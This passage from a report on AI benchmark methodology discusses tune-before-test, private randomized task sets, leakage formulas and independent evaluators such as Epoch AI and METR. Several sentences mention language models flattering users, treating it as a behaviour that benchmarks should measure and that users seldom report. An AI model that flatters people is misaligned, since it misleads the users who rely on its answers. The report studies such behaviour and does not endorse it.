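One experiment estimated how much tuning models would need before testing so that extra training could not easily change their ranking. Qwen2.5 models of several sizes were trained on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to (for example, whether "it" means the cup or the bag in "The cup doesn't fit in the bag because it is too big"). Size was used as a stand-in for ability, and a curve was fitted to each model's scores. Without tuning, 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples, would be enough to change the ranking. If every model were first tuned for 500 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model would need 5,890 more to match the 14-billion-parameter one. After 3,000 steps of tuning, any change in the ranking would take at least 384,668 more, or about 3 million examples.

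The figure of 384,668 steps is extrapolated from the fitted curves, and a small error in where a curve levels off could change it enormously. All the models also came from one family and had probably been prepared in similar ways, whereas rival companies' models may differ in ways that a single curve per model doesn't capture. The experiment is stronger evidence that overtaking gets harder as tuning increases than it is for the exact number.

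The right amount of tuning also depends on how much developers gain from a higher rank, which the evaluator doesn't know. The theory assumes each model's ability is fixed, so it shows that developers would stop spending money on practice, but not that they would spend it on building better models instead. That seems likely if a better model is the only remaining way to rise in the ranking, though a developer might just ignore the leaderboard.

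### More agreement between tests

The best evidence for tune-before-test is that it makes different benchmarks agree. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's training material. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

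The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that, on average, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the tuning and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before tuning, even benchmarks on the same subject often disagreed. The two mathematics tests had a tau of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 after tuning.

Agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is right, since two tests can share the same fault. Fine-tuning might also make rankings agree because some models learn more easily from that method. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this second possibility. Among models that had not been trained to follow instructions, those that predicted text better before fine-tuning generally scored higher after it. The common ranking therefore seems to reflect something the models already had before fine-tuning.

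The study covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The method also takes a lot of compute, since testing 61 models on 24 benchmarks at three training settings required 4,392 fine-tuning runs.

Suitable practice material is also hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that contests such as the AIME have no official training set, and that the one supplied with MMLU consists largely of reading comprehension, although the test is about general knowledge. When they fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from one of four collections of reasoning problems, its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection they used. An evaluator's choice of practice material could therefore determine which model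 ranks first.

Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question first teaches the model the format. The model then trains on the test questions without seeing the answers, and gets a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. If five of its eight attempts at a problem give 12, those five are rewarded, whether or not 12 is correct. Using a different question in the first step changed the final score by less than one point. Scores also improved on test questions the model had not trained on, so it had not merely adapted to particular problems.

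Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other teams had trained further to reason. Those versions led by an average of 27 points in the published results, but the lead almost disappeared once all the models had been given the same practice. Only one version, trained on the reasoning of a much stronger model, kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their practice is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training that several of the other versions had received. It may have quickly taught the original model the same skill, in which case the 27 points were a real improvement that took little training to achieve.

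Tune-before-test also differs from an ordinary benchmark in that it measures what a model could do after adaptation. That matters to a company that plans to fine-tune a model, but most people use models as they come. If an evaluator fine-tuned every model before testing how often it says "I don't know", or how readily it flatters people, the tuning could overwrite the behaviour being tested. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains useful for judging a model that is ready for use.

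The evaluator also needs either the model's parameters or a service for fine-tuning it. A company that keeps its parameters secret would have to offer fine-tuning, and the evaluator would have to trust that the company ran it as requested.

### Keeping developers guessing

Equal practice doesn't help with abilities that the benchmark leaves out. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer that may know about others.

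They first prove that a fixed, published set of tasks can't guarantee the best model for society if it leaves something out. The developer chooses whichever model scores highest on the published tasks, and in the worst case a different model would have been much better on a missing task. Training for one test often improves other abilities too, but the published score gives the developer no reason to make sure it does.

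Their solution is to draw the test at random from a private set. The developer then prepares for what it expects. Suppose that users need coding, writing and medical advice equally, and that a model's score on each is ten times the square root of the percentage of effort that goes into it. The developer's best choice depends on its expectations:

| What the developer expects | Coding | Writing | Medicine | Average for users |
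|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only coding | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Each subject equally likely | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Coding 80% likely, the others 10% each | 98 | 12 | 12 | 41 |

This table doesn't include the contents of the private set, because the developer's choice depends on what it expects the test to cover. A test made up entirely of coding questions would still encourage a broad model if the developer thought medicine was just as likely to be tested. A developer that expected mostly coding questions would specialise almost completely, even if the actual test was well balanced.

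Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to users is at most

4*B* × *d*

where *B* is the range of possible scores and *d* is the share of the developer's expectations that would have to move to match what users need. In the last row of the table, *d* is 47%, so the formula allows a loss of 187 points on a 100-point scale. The actual loss is 17. The proof does show that the loss disappears when the developer expects the right tasks, but the formula is too loose to estimate the loss when it doesn't.

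### How the secret gets out

An evaluator that publishes new results every month gradually reveals what its test is like. Truong and colleagues consider a developer that starts with the right expectations and adjusts them after each task it sees. If *F* is the number of tasks that matter to society and the developer has seen *m* draws, its new expectations give a weight of *m*/(*m* + *F*) to what it has seen and the rest to what it believed at first. The loss is therefore at most

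4*B* × *m*/(*m* + *F*)

With 1,000 tasks and a 100-point scale, the limit is 4 points after 10 draws and 36 after 100. Once *m* passes a third of *F*, the limit is more than *B* and is uninformative, because the loss can never be more than the whole range of scores. *F* includes tasks the evaluator has never thought of, so nobody can know its value for a real benchmark. The formula is best read as a reason to reveal few tasks compared with everything users do.

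Revealing few tasks makes the results noisy, though. If a model gets about 80% of tasks right, a score based on four tasks has a standard error of 20 points, and one based on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4. Truong and colleagues derive a compromise, which is roughly

tasks per round = *σ* × √(*ρF*)

where *σ* is the spread of scores between tasks and *ρ* is the share of the test that the evaluator corrects each round. With 10,000 tasks in society, a correction rate of 4% and a spread of 0.4, this gives eight tasks per round. The standard error would then be 14 points, which is useless for ranking models that are a point or two apart. The formula treats the variance of the score and the loss to users as if they were equally bad, so an evaluator who needs precise rankings would have to use more tasks and accept more leakage.

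A benchmark could avoid part of this problem by testing on hundreds of tasks and publishing only the average score. This works only if the developer can't see the tasks, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question.

### New questions or new kinds of task?

New questions of the same kind don't stop a developer from specialising. If an evaluator writes fresh coding problems every month, the developer still knows the test covers coding and can keep neglecting medical advice.

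Truong and colleagues have the evaluator look each round for gaps between its test and what people need, then change part of the test to address one of them. If each round corrects 10% of the remaining bias, about half of the original bias is left after seven rounds and a tenth after 22, plus an error that persists because each correction is imprecise. Changing the test also makes the developer's knowledge of it go out of date, so the evaluator can reveal more about it.

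Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The task pool had 400 questions that depended on eight underlying skills, but the evaluator knew only 90 of the questions, covering four skills. Publishing more of those 90 didn't make the simulated developer work on the other four skills. Drawing test questions in secret did, if the developer knew of all eight skills and had enough questions to practise on. When results were published repeatedly and the evaluator never corrected its test, the loss to users kept growing. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and correcting the test slowly, which they say many benchmarks do by default. The simulated developer followed the theory's rules, so the results can't show whether a real developer would.

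Finding the gaps is the hardest part. Truong and colleagues suggest using incident reports, user complaints, and audits of which languages and skills a test covers. In their example, people are more likely to complain about worse failures. That may be true of software that crashes, but people seldom complain about an answer that flatters them or a false statement they don't notice. An evaluator who relied on complaints would therefore find some of the faults described in this report much later than others.

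### What evaluators and developers do now

Some developers, including those of Olmo Hybrid, use one group of benchmarks while they build a model and set another aside until it is finished. The score on the set-aside tests is the fairer one to publish, because any luck that helped a version win on the development tests won't carry over.

Set-aside tests reveal more if they also differ in format from the development tests. But if a developer sees a poor result, changes the model and runs the same tests again, they become development tests too. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's word that this didn't happen.

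Other benchmarks change their questions regularly. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks every month using recent material. This makes memorised answers less useful, but a higher score in June than in May may only mean that June's questions were easier. To measure progress, the evaluator has to run older models on the new questions.

New kinds of task arrive much more slowly. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year. The limit was therefore the work of adding benchmarks, not the supply of them. Developers adjust their training every few months, so a benchmark that takes years to broaden can't keep up.

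A third approach is for an outside organisation to keep the questions private, as Epoch AI does with nearly all of FrontierMath. This makes the questions harder to train on but leaves fewer people to check them. Most outside mathematicians could not have looked for the errors that Epoch eventually found. SWE-bench Verified was public, which let models learn its answers but also let OpenAI examine its faults in detail. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

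An evaluator can recover some of that accountability by publishing retired questions and letting outside experts inspect the current ones in confidence. Publishing retired questions reveals what the test is like, but this matters less if the next version covers different kinds of task.

Hiding a benchmark's questions makes it harder for developers to prepare for them. But secrecy can also hide bad results from the public, as it did in the private tests that Singh and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena. An evaluator could hide its questions and still publish every result, including those of versions that a company later abandons.

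Independent evaluation is expensive because someone has to pay experts to write and check the questions, and tune-before-test adds the cost of training every model. Developers can afford this, but they have an interest in the result, as OpenAI did when it helped to fund FrontierMath. An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still need their permission to test an unreleased model. It may also need permission to publish its findings, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Closer access to a company's models lets an evaluator find out more, but also makes it more dependent on that company's goodwill.

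The table compares these remedies and includes two from earlier sections, stated penalties for wrong answers and ratings that ignore duplicate prompts:

| Remedy | Distortion it addresses | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune-before-test | Some models have practised for the test more than others | A proof, and closer agreement between 24 benchmarks | How models behave as released, and how to test closed ones |
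| Random draws from a private set | Developers neglect abilities that the test leaves out | A proof and a simulation | Whether developers expect the right tasks |
| New questions of the same kind | Models have seen the answers | Retests on which some models' scores fell | Practice for the format, and comparisons over time |
| New kinds of task | Developers learn what the test covers | A proof and a simulation | How to find gaps that users don't report |
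| Tests set aside during development | The chosen version was partly lucky | The statistics of choosing the highest score | Whether the developer really waited |
| Private tests run by outsiders | Developers train on the questions or report only good results | Individual cases, such as FrontierMath | Hidden errors, funding and access |
| Stated penalties for wrong answers | Guessing pays | Training experiments with similar rewards | Whether models also abstain when nobody states a penalty |
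| Ratings that ignore duplicates | Common prompts dominate the ranking | A test with 17 models and added copies of prompts | How to reflect what most users need |
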